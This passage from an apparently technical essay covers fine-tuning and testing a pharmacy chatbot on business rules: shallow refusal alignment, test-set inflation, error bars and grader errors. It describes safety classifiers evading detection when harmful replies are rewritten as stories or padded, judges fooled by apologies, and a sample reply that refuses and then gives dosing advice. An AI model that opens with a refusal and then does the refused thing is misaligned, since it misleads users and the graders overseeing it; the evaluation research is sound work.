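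The refusals did indicate what kind of request they answered, because each gave a reason, such as that the assistant could not give instructions for committing a crime. The pharmacy's "I can't advise on changing the dose of a prescription medicine" does the same. A bare "I can't help with that" would give the model much less information about when to use it.

Leaving out the prompts also seems to have made refusals less precise, at least for Llama. With 500 refusals in the training data, Llama wrongly refused 29% of harmless XSTest prompts when trained on replies alone and 13% when trained with prompts. The rates for Gemma 2 9B were closer, at 20% and 16%, and An and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall. Formatting also became less exact. On a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama met 77% of them after training on prompts and replies from another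 dataset, Alpaca, and 69% after training on the replies alone. In one case, the user asked for keywords after each question, separated by semicolons, but the model trained on replies alone put them before the question and used commas.

### The opening words

If the model already knows how to refuse, training may need to change only how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. Without any further training, that figure fell to 2.1% when the researchers started the pretrained model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

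Qi and colleagues also compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position in a reply. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They trace this partly to the training examples, since people who write sample refusals refuse from the first word and don't naturally write replies that start to help and then stop.

The pharmacy's 50 dosing examples have the same gap. A customer might write, "When do you close, and can I take two tablets if I missed one yesterday?" A natural reply starts with the closing time. Every example starts with the refusal, so the examples don't determine whether the model will decline to answer the second question after answering the first.

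Later work suggests that a different training method can affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training in stages lowered the probability of unsafe text at each position. The total reduction over the reply was about three times that of standard direct preference optimization in all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the reduction was still 2.7 times as large on average.

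According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. This separation was strong at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. A model can therefore hold information about a reply's harmfulness that has little effect on what it writes next.

### Where more examples keep helping

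The objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis come mostly from tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples, for maths, coding, questions that take several steps, and checkable instructions. Scores roughly followed a power law:

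$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data then multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 4, for instance, a doubling would raise the score by about 19%. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, but nothing in it suggests that a few hundred examples are enough. It was less regular for checkable instructions than for the other tasks.

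Raghavendra's team then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. This supports part of LIMA's claim, because the models needed few examples to learn style. But a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved only 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. A language-model judge still preferred the LIMA-trained model's replies in 84.4% of comparisons. Hewitt's team also used a language-model judge, so their win rates are good evidence about general helpfulness but weaker evidence about accuracy.

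Refusals are among the behaviours that need little training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of an aligned model's behaviour a pretrained model could reproduce when only its final output layer was changed. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the changed model still did worse than the aligned model on maths and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful.

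Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using different standards. They replace the question of how many examples a task needs with how much information it needs:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score and $\theta$ is the pretrained model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights, and $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches the score. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers wrote many programs containing prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of added weights, and recorded the length of the shortest one that reached the score.

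The model itself compresses the examples, so text to which it already assigns high probability takes up little space. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. This bit count is the training loss in different units. Counting examples can mislead because 50 predictable replies can contain less new information than five surprising ones.

Without help, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching the best available score with the smaller Olmo3-7B took far more, about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. A short program can therefore be enough for good performance, even though the last improvements require a much longer one. This fits Raghavendra's results, as well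 as Han and Huang's finding that checkable instructions benefited from more data.

For models that their developers had already post-trained, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers had included training data for both tests, which may partly explain this. Still, a pharmacy that starts from a finished chat model probably needs less data than one that starts from a pretrained model.

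### What a rule requires

None of these studies trained a model on a business's rule set, so applying their findings to the pharmacy takes some inference. The model can already decline to give advice, and a small number of examples should make it do so often. The ten-example result in the previous section is consistent with this. The phone number in rule 1 is new to the model, but it is only one fact.

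Rule 5 may be harder because training has to work against a habit. People who write "I've checked your order" in customer-service messages have usually checked it. The model has learned the sentence from them, and may use it even when it has looked nothing up.

A model that can refuse also has to learn where a rule stops applying, and for that it needs contrasting cases, such as the near-misses in Li and colleagues' training set.

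A rule can also depend on facts the model doesn't have. If a medicine became available without a prescription after the model's pretraining ended, the model might apply rule 3 perfectly and still decline to discuss the dose, because it learned that the medicine needs a prescription. Rule 6 depends on which decisions this shop leaves to its staff, which the model could not learn from pretraining.

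A model that has been taught such a fact must also be able to use it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. After training on the direct questions and their answers, the model got 65% of those questions right but only 37% of the two-step ones. When the researchers first trained it to reason in steps, the scores rose to 81% and 55%. They rose again, to 86% and 71%, when the researchers put the event in that second model's prompt.

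Applying rule 3 to a reclassified medicine is a two-step task of this sort. A model might correctly answer "Does this need a prescription?" and then ignore the answer when a customer asks about the dose. For facts that change, a line in the system prompt is probably the safer choice. (A later section compares documents with conversations as ways to train facts into a model.)

### Three policies for the same 50 examples

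A small training set can be enough to change a model's behaviour and still leave most of that behaviour undecided. Take rule 3 again, and suppose that all 50 of its examples resemble the lisinopril message. A customer names a prescription medicine and asks about changing their own dose, and the assistant declines. At least three policies, meaning general ways of deciding how to reply, would produce exactly those 50 replies:

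- **Intended:** decline to recommend a dose of a prescription medicine, whatever form the request takes.
- **Broad:** decline whenever a message names a prescription medicine.
- **Narrow:** decline when customers ask about their own dose, and otherwise do as asked.

They differ only on other prompts.

| Prompt | Intended | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm on 5 mg of ramipril. Can I take two tonight?" | Declines | Declines | Declines |
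| "Which strengths of ramipril do you stock?" | Answers | Declines | Answers |
| "Write a leaflet telling patients how to adjust their ramipril dose." | Declines | Declines | Writes the doses |

The training loss depends only on the probabilities of the target replies. If the three policies give those replies the same probabilities, they have the same loss, and training has no reason to favour the intended one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what decides between them. For the narrow and intended policies and a set of examples $D$,

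$$\frac{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}{P(\text{intended}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}{P(D\mid\text{intended})}\times\frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{intended})}$$

Both policies predict the examples equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the narrow policy was three times as likely as the intended one before training, it is still three times as likely after 50 examples, or after 5,000 of the same kind. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation. But it starts from the pretrained weights and, in the pharmacy's case, makes only 50 small updates, so the model's new behavior is likely to be close to what it already tended to do.

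Those tendencies can favour different policies. In ordinary text, a pharmacist who won't discuss doses will still say what is in stock, which favours the intended policy over the broad one. But leaflets about medicines usually state doses, which favours the narrow policy when a customer asks for a leaflet. The trained model could easily follow one policy on the second prompt and another on the third.

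Hewitt's single-task models show how strong these tendencies can be. Every example given to the poetry model was consistent with writing a poem in reply to anything, but the model didn't learn to do that. Hewitt and colleagues observed that such models kept to their trained behaviour only on instructions like those in training and followed other instructions normally. This is reassuring for a pharmacy worried about over-refusal, but a model that had learned a narrow policy would behave the same way. Refusals have also sometimes spread too far. Bianchi and colleagues' models became overly cautious about harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, even though their training data included plenty of ordinary instructions.

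Very uniform training data may add to that spread. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with that of the original models on unrelated web text. The average difference over the first few tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to something all their training examples shared. Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed these traces, though it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour. Traces in a model's internal activity may not change its replies, so this is only indirect evidence for the broad policy.

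Varying the examples would help the pharmacy more than adding similar ones. Another 50 examples of customers asking to halve a tablet would still fit all three policies. A few questions about stock with plain answers would count against the broad policy, and a few leaflet requests in which the assistant leaves out the doses would count against the narrow one.

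## Test questions drawn from the same source as the training data

A test can distinguish the intended policy from the broad and narrow ones only if it includes prompts to which the broad and narrow policies would reply differently from the intended one. A test drawn from the same source as the training examples may include no such prompts.

### One template, 400 conversations

Instead of writing hundreds of conversations by hand, a developer can have a language model write them from a template, a fixed request with blanks to fill. The pharmacy's template might read, "Write a message from a customer about [topic], then a reply that follows this rule: [rule]." The developer fills the blanks from a list of topics and the six rules, collects 400 conversations, shuffles them, and uses the first 300 for training and the other 100 for testing. The two sets differ only by chance, so any pattern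 that comes from the template or the model that wrote the conversations appears in both.

| Feature | Both sets | A real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One of 20 common medicines | An eye drop that wasn't on the list |
| Phrasing | Complete, correctly spelled sentences | "ran out of the white ones, 2 of the old ok??" |
| Length | Two or three sentences | A pasted hospital letter with a question at the end |
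| Turns | One message and one reply | An objection to the assistant's previous answer |
| Cues that a rule applies | A medicine's name and a number of milligrams | Neither |

The cues can inflate the score the most. If every dosing question gives a strength in milligrams, a model could pass by declining any question that contains "mg" instead of following rule 3, and no question in this test would reveal the difference.

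Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. A program can delete any test question that shares a long run of words with a training example, but the remaining questions still come from the same template as the training data, with the same length, tidy phrasing and unit (milligrams).

Exact matching also misses reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool for finding approximate matches in very large text collections, flagged 36 suspect test items that an exact search had not. Its developers checked them by hand. Of the items they describe, they labelled most as leaked content and at least one as a leaked template.

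There is some evidence that such overlap also raises scores on questions with no counterpart in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger (2026) fine-tuned models on reworded benchmark questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 or 11 points when the share of reworded questions was realistic. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. A developer could therefore delete every test question that has a reworded version in the training data and still get an inflated score on the rest.

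The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, and training on questions that only covered similar subjects produced no such gain. The experiments also measured accuracy on benchmarks, not how well a model follows a set of rules, so the pharmacy can't use the 22 points as an estimate of its own error.

### The score as a weighted average

An overall score depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. If $w_g$ is the share of the test made up of prompts of type $g$, and $c_g$ is the compliance rate on that type, then

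$$C_{\text{test}}=\sum_g w_g\,c_g$$

The formula for the compliance rate in actual use is the same, except that each type is weighted by its share of the messages customers send.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives three types of prompt. In a direct question, a user asks whether to take two tablets. In an indirect question, a user might say, "My sister doubles hers when her blood pressure is up, so I suppose that's fine." In a multi-step task, a member of staff might ask the assistant to summarise and draft replies to five emails, one of which contains a question about a dose.

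| Prompt type | Compliance | Share of the test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Indirect question | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Multi-step task | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| **Overall compliance** | | **95%** | **80%** |

With the test's weights, the score is 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70%, or about 95%. With weights that match actual use, it is 0.50 × 98% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.20 × 50%, or 80%. The model is the same in both calculations and the grader made no mistakes, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the mix of questions.

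Even 10,000 questions in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 95% more precise. The test has no multi-step tasks, so the score would be the same whether the assistant failed all such tasks or none. Compliance in use, however, would be 70% if it failed all of them and 90% if it failed none.

The mix can also hide which of two models is better. A second model that followed the rules on 96% of direct questions and 90% of everything else would also score 95% on this test. In use, it would follow them 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the first model.

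A developer who has measured compliance on each type of question can easily correct the score by using each type's share of real messages in the formula. The shares come from the message logs, or from an estimate if the assistant hasn't launched yet. The test needs enough questions of each type, though. With 100 test questions, only ten are indirect, and seven passes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

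### What 60 questions can establish

Suppose the model passes all 60 of its original test questions. If its true failure rate on such questions is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^{60}$. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

A model with a perfect score on 60 questions could therefore still fail in one of every 20 replies. For a single rule tested with ten questions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 questions without a failure, which is as many as the pharmacy has training examples.

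The most familiar formula for error bars gives a very different answer here. It rests on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve:

$$C\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is the score and $n$ is the number of questions. When every answer is right, $C$ is 1 and the error bar has no width at all. With 57 passes out of 60, the interval runs from 89% to slightly over 100%, an impossible rate.

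Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 60 passes out of 60, the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%.

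*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula, but most of its worked examples have thousands of questions. Bowyer and her co-authors object to using the formula on small sets, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. For a pharmacy with ten questions per rule, the advice from Bowyer and her co-authors is the better fit.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population, and the error bar covers only the chance variation in drawing that sample. An interval of 86% to 98% can therefore be correct for the template's questions even if compliance is 80% when the pharmacy uses the model.

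Miller also explains why repeated answers can't replace more questions. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the developer might collect ten replies to each of the 60 prompts. Averaging the replies reduces that randomness, but not the variation that comes from which questions the test happens to include. In one of his examples, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

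The same paper shows how to compare models more precisely. If the trained model and a control answer the same questions, the developer can analyse the difference on each question, which largely removes the effect of question difficulty. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third without adding any questions.

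### Questions in families

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but questions from the same template usually aren't. "Can I take two ramipril tonight?" and "Can I take two atorvastatin tonight?" share a template. A model that passes the first will probably pass the second, so the second adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure this with a within-family correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all the questions in a family always pass or fail together. With $n$ questions in families of $m$, the number of independent questions that would carry the same amount of information is

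$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 200 questions come in 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they are equivalent to 200 / 5.5, or about 36, independent questions. If the model passed all 200, the upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 8%, compared with the 1.5% a developer would calculate by treating all the questions as independent.

Adding more questions from the same families provides almost no new information. A test ten times as large, with 2,000 questions in the same 20 families, would be only as informative as 40 independent questions, while 200 questions in 100 families of two would be as informative as 133. For a fixed amount of work, the developer should write more families and fewer variations of each.

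In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school maths problems into templates with many variants, and measured a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% error bars on the ten-template tests contained the true score only about half the time.

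These figures come from one small maths model. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.03 for a typical system. Nobody can know the pharmacy's figure in advance, but variations on a single dosing question look more like Qiu's maths templates than like different tasks from one software project.

Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which estimates this effect from the test results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), calculates the clustered error from a table of results. But the method needs a fair number of families. In Bowyer's simulations of small tests with grouped questions, clustered errors were still too small, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups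 gave reliable intervals at every size. When there are very few families, Qiu's solution is to take the correlation from earlier results, such as the pharmacy's tests of previous versions.

### Using up a held-out set

A question set can also stop being a fair test when developers use it to choose between versions of a model, even if none of its questions enter the training data. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one with the best test score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints would all comply 90% of the time in the long run, and their results on 60 questions vary independently. The best of the ten would then score between 95% and 96% on average. Choosing the best score always biases the result upward, but usually by less than in this example, because checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same questions.

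Reading the failures and rewriting the training data has a stronger effect. Suppose the model tells a customer it's fine to skip tonight's tablet and take two tomorrow. The developer writes five training examples about doubling up after a missed dose and trains again, and the model passes. It may have improved on missed doses, but that test question now measures whether the repair worked, and the next score no longer estimates how the model handles mistakes the developer hasn't seen. After a few rounds, the developer has in effect trained the model on the test questions it failed.

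Statisticians described this danger long before language models were trained to follow rules. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly test models on one fixed test set and the organisers then score the best entries on a new one. Comparing the two scores often revealed significant overfitting to the reused set. A follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), offers an algorithm that lets analysts use the same held-out data many times without overfitting to it.

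A simpler remedy for a small project is to split the questions into a development set, for choosing checkpoints and reading failures, and a final set that the developer does not use until all the choices are made. If the final result leads to another round of training, the next final test needs new questions.

### Averages over rules, and the case of SpecAlign

An average over rules can hide the fact that a model always breaks one of them. If a model follows 11 rules perfectly and always breaks the twelfth, its average score across the rules is 92%. The more rules there are, the less one broken rule lowers the average.

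In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report scores of this kind for a method close to the pharmacy's. They sampled ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from a long list based on OpenAI's published specification for its models. One language model then wrote prompts meant to provoke a violation, and another answered them. Whenever an answer broke a rule, the researchers paired it with a compliant one, which they got by showing the rules to the model they were about to train.

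This produced between 277 and 720 pairs for each rule set. Training combined SFT with direct preference optimization and also used about 4,000 general examples, so the results don't show what SFT on a few hundred conversations would do alone. A judge measured compliance by scoring each reply from 0 to 1 on every rule.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gains across the ten rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
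| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.02 to 0.23 |

The paper describes its improvements as absolute gains of 1.8% to 26.9%, but its results table shows that these are relative gains. The 26.9% gain is a rise from 0.52 to 0.66, or 14 points. The range also omits the largest relative gain in the table, 32.3%, for a rise from 0.70 to 0.92.

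Wang's team made the test more independent than a random split by building the test sets separately from the training data. For each item, they used a model picked at random from a pool that included GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4.1. This makes it less likely that a trained model scored well just by learning one generator's patterns. But the separation was incomplete, because GLM-4.5-Air also answered the prompts in the training data, and each model's test covered the same rule set as its training.

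Compliance rose in all 30 combinations of model and rule set. This is good evidence that the method improves compliance with rules the model has trained on, for generated prompts of roughly this kind. A version trained only on general examples, which serves as the neutral control described earlier, scored lower, so the rule-specific data probably mattered.

A developer can't tell from the averages how often a trained model breaks a rule, because the judge scores every reply on every rule, including rules that the prompt has nothing to do with. For example, a reply about opening hours gets full marks on the rule against gore. If a prompt tests two rules out of ten and the model breaks both, the reply can still score 0.8, though it would count as a failure in the pharmacy's compliance rate.

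The researchers chose their mix of SFT and preference data because it gave the highest compliance score. If they compared the mixes on the final test sets, this reuse likely also inflated the winning score slightly.

Small differences in their additional tests can mean little. Most of the scores on safety, over-refusal and checkable instructions are whole multiples of 1/59, which suggests that each test had 59 prompts. If so, several of the reported improvements in following checkable instructions, at 1.7 points each, are differences of one reply.

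Wang and colleagues themselves list behaviour in open-ended conversations and long-term use as open questions. Their results can't settle how one of these models would behave 40 messages into a conversation with a real customer. (A later section covers tests that change the task, the length or the setting.)

### When a matching test is enough

In-distribution tests are still the right way to find out whether training worked at all, which a developer needs to know first. If the pharmacy's model fails 30% of prompts like its training examples, there is little point in testing it on leaflets or in Polish. If it passes nearly all of them and then fails on leaflets, the developer knows that the training data lacked variety and that another epoch probably won't help.

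A test drawn from the same source as the training data can be enough when the prompts in use match it. Suppose customers can reach the assistant only through a form, where they pick a medicine from one menu and one of eight questions from another. The developer can generate every combination and test a random sample, so the test questions come from the same source as the customers' prompts.

Drawing test questions from the same source also works well for a pharmacy that already has thousands of real messages. If it writes compliant replies to a random 400 of them and holds out 100, the mix of messages in the test matches the mix in use, including indirect questions and bad spelling. The pharmacy should put all of one customer's messages on the same side of the split, since they form a family. Testing on messages from a later month than the training data would give an early warning if customers'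 questions change.

It is therefore a mistake to assume, without checking, that the test questions match what customers will ask. Most developers in the pharmacy's position have no logs of customer questions before launch, and a generated test contains only the kinds of questions the template's author expected.

### What a question set should add

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing tests into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse. Its example is a network that recognises forks. A familiar fork from a new angle is hardly new. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined one lies between known cases. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far from all of them. The essay offers no measurements, but it helps to consider how far each question is from the training data when planning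 a test. For rule 3, a new medicine is close to the training data and the leaflet is far from it.

The pharmacy should keep its 100 held-out questions and add at least four things.

Shuffling individual conversations before splitting them puts variants of the same template in both the training and test sets. The developer should instead assign each whole template to one set, so that the test uses only unseen templates. In his first split, Qiu separated the templates but overlooked that several came from the same original question, so most of the original questions in one set also appeared in the other. For the pharmacy, everything that grew out of one seed idea, such as all the messages about a missed dose, should stay in the same set.

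Someone who has read the six rules but none of the training examples should write some of the prompts. A pharmacist who answers the phone would be a good choice, and a different language model with a different template would cost less. It helps to change one thing at a time, because if the pharmacy changes the author and the template together and the score drops, it won't know which change was responsible. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) takes this approach with programs that detect machine-written text, testing each one on texts from new prompts, then from new models, then from new datasets.

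The test for each refusal rule needs some harmless questions that closely resemble the ones the model should refuse. The developer should report the share of these harmless questions that the model refuses, and keep it separate from the compliance rate.

Each rule should have its own score, reported with the number of questions, the number of families and an interval. A score of 10 out of 10 from one family is much weaker evidence than 58 out of 60 from 60 families, although the percentage is higher.

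Writing the test prompts can take more work than writing the training data did. Sixty unrelated prompts for each of six rules is 360 prompts, compared with 300 training examples. But not every rule needs to be tested with the same precision. Sixty prompts may be too few for Rule 4, which protects other people's prescriptions. Twenty are plenty for the closing line, because a program can check for it in every live reply and add it when it's missing.

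## How automated graders inflate compliance

Even a well-designed question set gives the wrong score if the grader misjudges the replies. One person can mark the pharmacy's 60 test replies in about an hour. But running 360 prompts on ten checkpoints and the two controls produces 4,320 replies, and a program or another model usually marks them.

### One reply, three graders

Suppose the dizzy customer gets this reply: "I can't advise on changing the dose of a prescription medicine. Many people do take half a tablet when lisinopril makes them dizzy, though, and that should be fine until Monday. Pharmacist on duty: 555-0142".

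The reply opens with the required refusal and then breaks rule 3. A developer could grade it by phrase matching, with a short program that searches for expressions such as "I can't". The developer could also use a classifier, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, or a language-model judge that is given the text of rule 3.

| Grader | Likely verdict | Reason |
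|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Pass | The reply contains "I can't advise" |
| Trained safety classifier | Probably a pass | Polite advice about a common tablet doesn't look like dangerous content |
| Language-model judge given rule 3 | Should be a fail, but could be a pass | The advice is plain, but the reply opens and closes like a compliant one |

Phrase matching also marks good replies as failures. "Please speak to our pharmacist before you take less than your doctor prescribed" follows rule 3 but contains none of the usual refusal phrases. Even for rule 2, a careless search for "cure" would flag "secure payment". In tests with harmful requests, phrase matching counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the reply agrees to help and then offers nothing useful. Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024 partly to stop graders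 from counting such replies as harmful.

Classifiers use more of a reply than a few phrases, but a change of style can still cause errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on 100 replies, half of which at least two of three people had labelled harmful. A language model then rewrote the replies as stories. New human labels matched the original ones, so the rewriting hadn't changed which replies were harmful.

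| Classifier | Harmful replies passed | The same, as stories | Harmless replies failed | The same, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so the smaller differences mean little, but the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from six to 18. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each harmful reply, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, missed all 50. They designed that change as an attack, but the pharmacy's training data could produce a mild version of it by accident, because the target replies to dosing questions start with a harmless refusal and end with a harmless phone number.

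Language-model judges can also mistake an apology for a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". Both replies were equally safe, but nine judges favoured the one with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. In a more realistic test comparing replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points. The pharmacy's bad reply has the same structure, a refusal followed by the thing it refused to do. However, these judges date from 2024 and were choosing between two replies, so the figures don't show how often a current judge would pass the pharmacy's reply.

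### Whether the judge uses the rule

A judge model's verdict may barely depend on the rule in its prompt. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from a different area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not", without changing the case. The four general-purpose models changed only 7% to 9% of their verdicts. Their accuracy was 90% to 92% with the correct rule and within four percentage points of that without any rule.

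Most of these cases apparently contained enough information to reveal the correct verdict without the rule. On the few where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed at least 73% of verdicts, so the models can use a rule when the case alone isn't enough. The prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, which may sometimes have removed the relevant part. The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, did far worse, answering "compliant" almost every time and getting 51% of cases right. Its developers had trained it on a fixed list of harm categories, and a pharmacy that replaced those categories with its own rules might get equally useless verdicts.

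A rule that conflicts with what the judge learned in training is a harder test. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts but changed only about 5% on average. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", while keeping the same definitions, more than doubled the number of changed verdicts. The judges could evidently apply the definitions, but the word "safe" led them to use the standard they already had. In the main experiments the judges graded users' requests, but the researchers report a consistent pattern for replies.

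Rule 3 is close to what any general model has learned about medical advice, so a judge could apply it fairly well without reading it. Rule 6 is riskier. If it allows only this shop's staff to promise a delivery time, a judge could easily pass "We'll have it to you by noon", because shop assistants often say such things.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt with the same definition of harm and gave each to the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Three versions that differed only in phrasing gave results up to 20 points apart. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%.

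Most of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the measured rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. This suggests that wording matters most when the line between a good and a bad reply is unclear, as it often is for rules 5 and 6. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is best.

### The error formula

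Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Let $s$ be the share of compliant replies that it passes and $f$ the share of violations that it passes. If the true compliance rate is $p$, the reported rate $r$ is

$$r = sp + f(1-p)$$

The first term counts compliant replies that pass, and the second counts violations that pass. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

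Take a grader that passes 98% of compliant replies and half of all violations, and suppose that true compliance is 95%. Out of 1,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant replies | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Violations | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **956** | **44** | **1,000** |

The grader correctly classifies 931 compliant replies and 25 violations out of 1,000 replies, so it agrees with the truth 95.6% of the time but still misses half of the violations. Agreement is a poor measure here because violations are rare. A program that passed every reply would agree with the truth 95% of the time.

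The reported rate is also 95.6%, but the two figures match only because $f$ is exactly one half. This rate is only 0.6 points too high because the 19 good replies that failed nearly cancel the 25 violations that passed. At lower compliance these errors no longer cancel, so the same grader would report 88.4% if true compliance were 80%, and 74% if it were 50%. The inflation is therefore largest where the model complies least, which may well be on the prompts that differ most from its training data.

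The same errors shrink the measured differences between models. The grader multiplies every difference by $s-f$, here 0.48, so a gain from 80% to 95% would appear as a gain from 88.4% to 95.6%, about half its real size. The errors also mislead a developer who reads the failures to improve the training data. Of the 44 replies marked as failures, 19 comply, and the developer never sees the 25 violations that the grader passed.

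### Measuring the grader's errors

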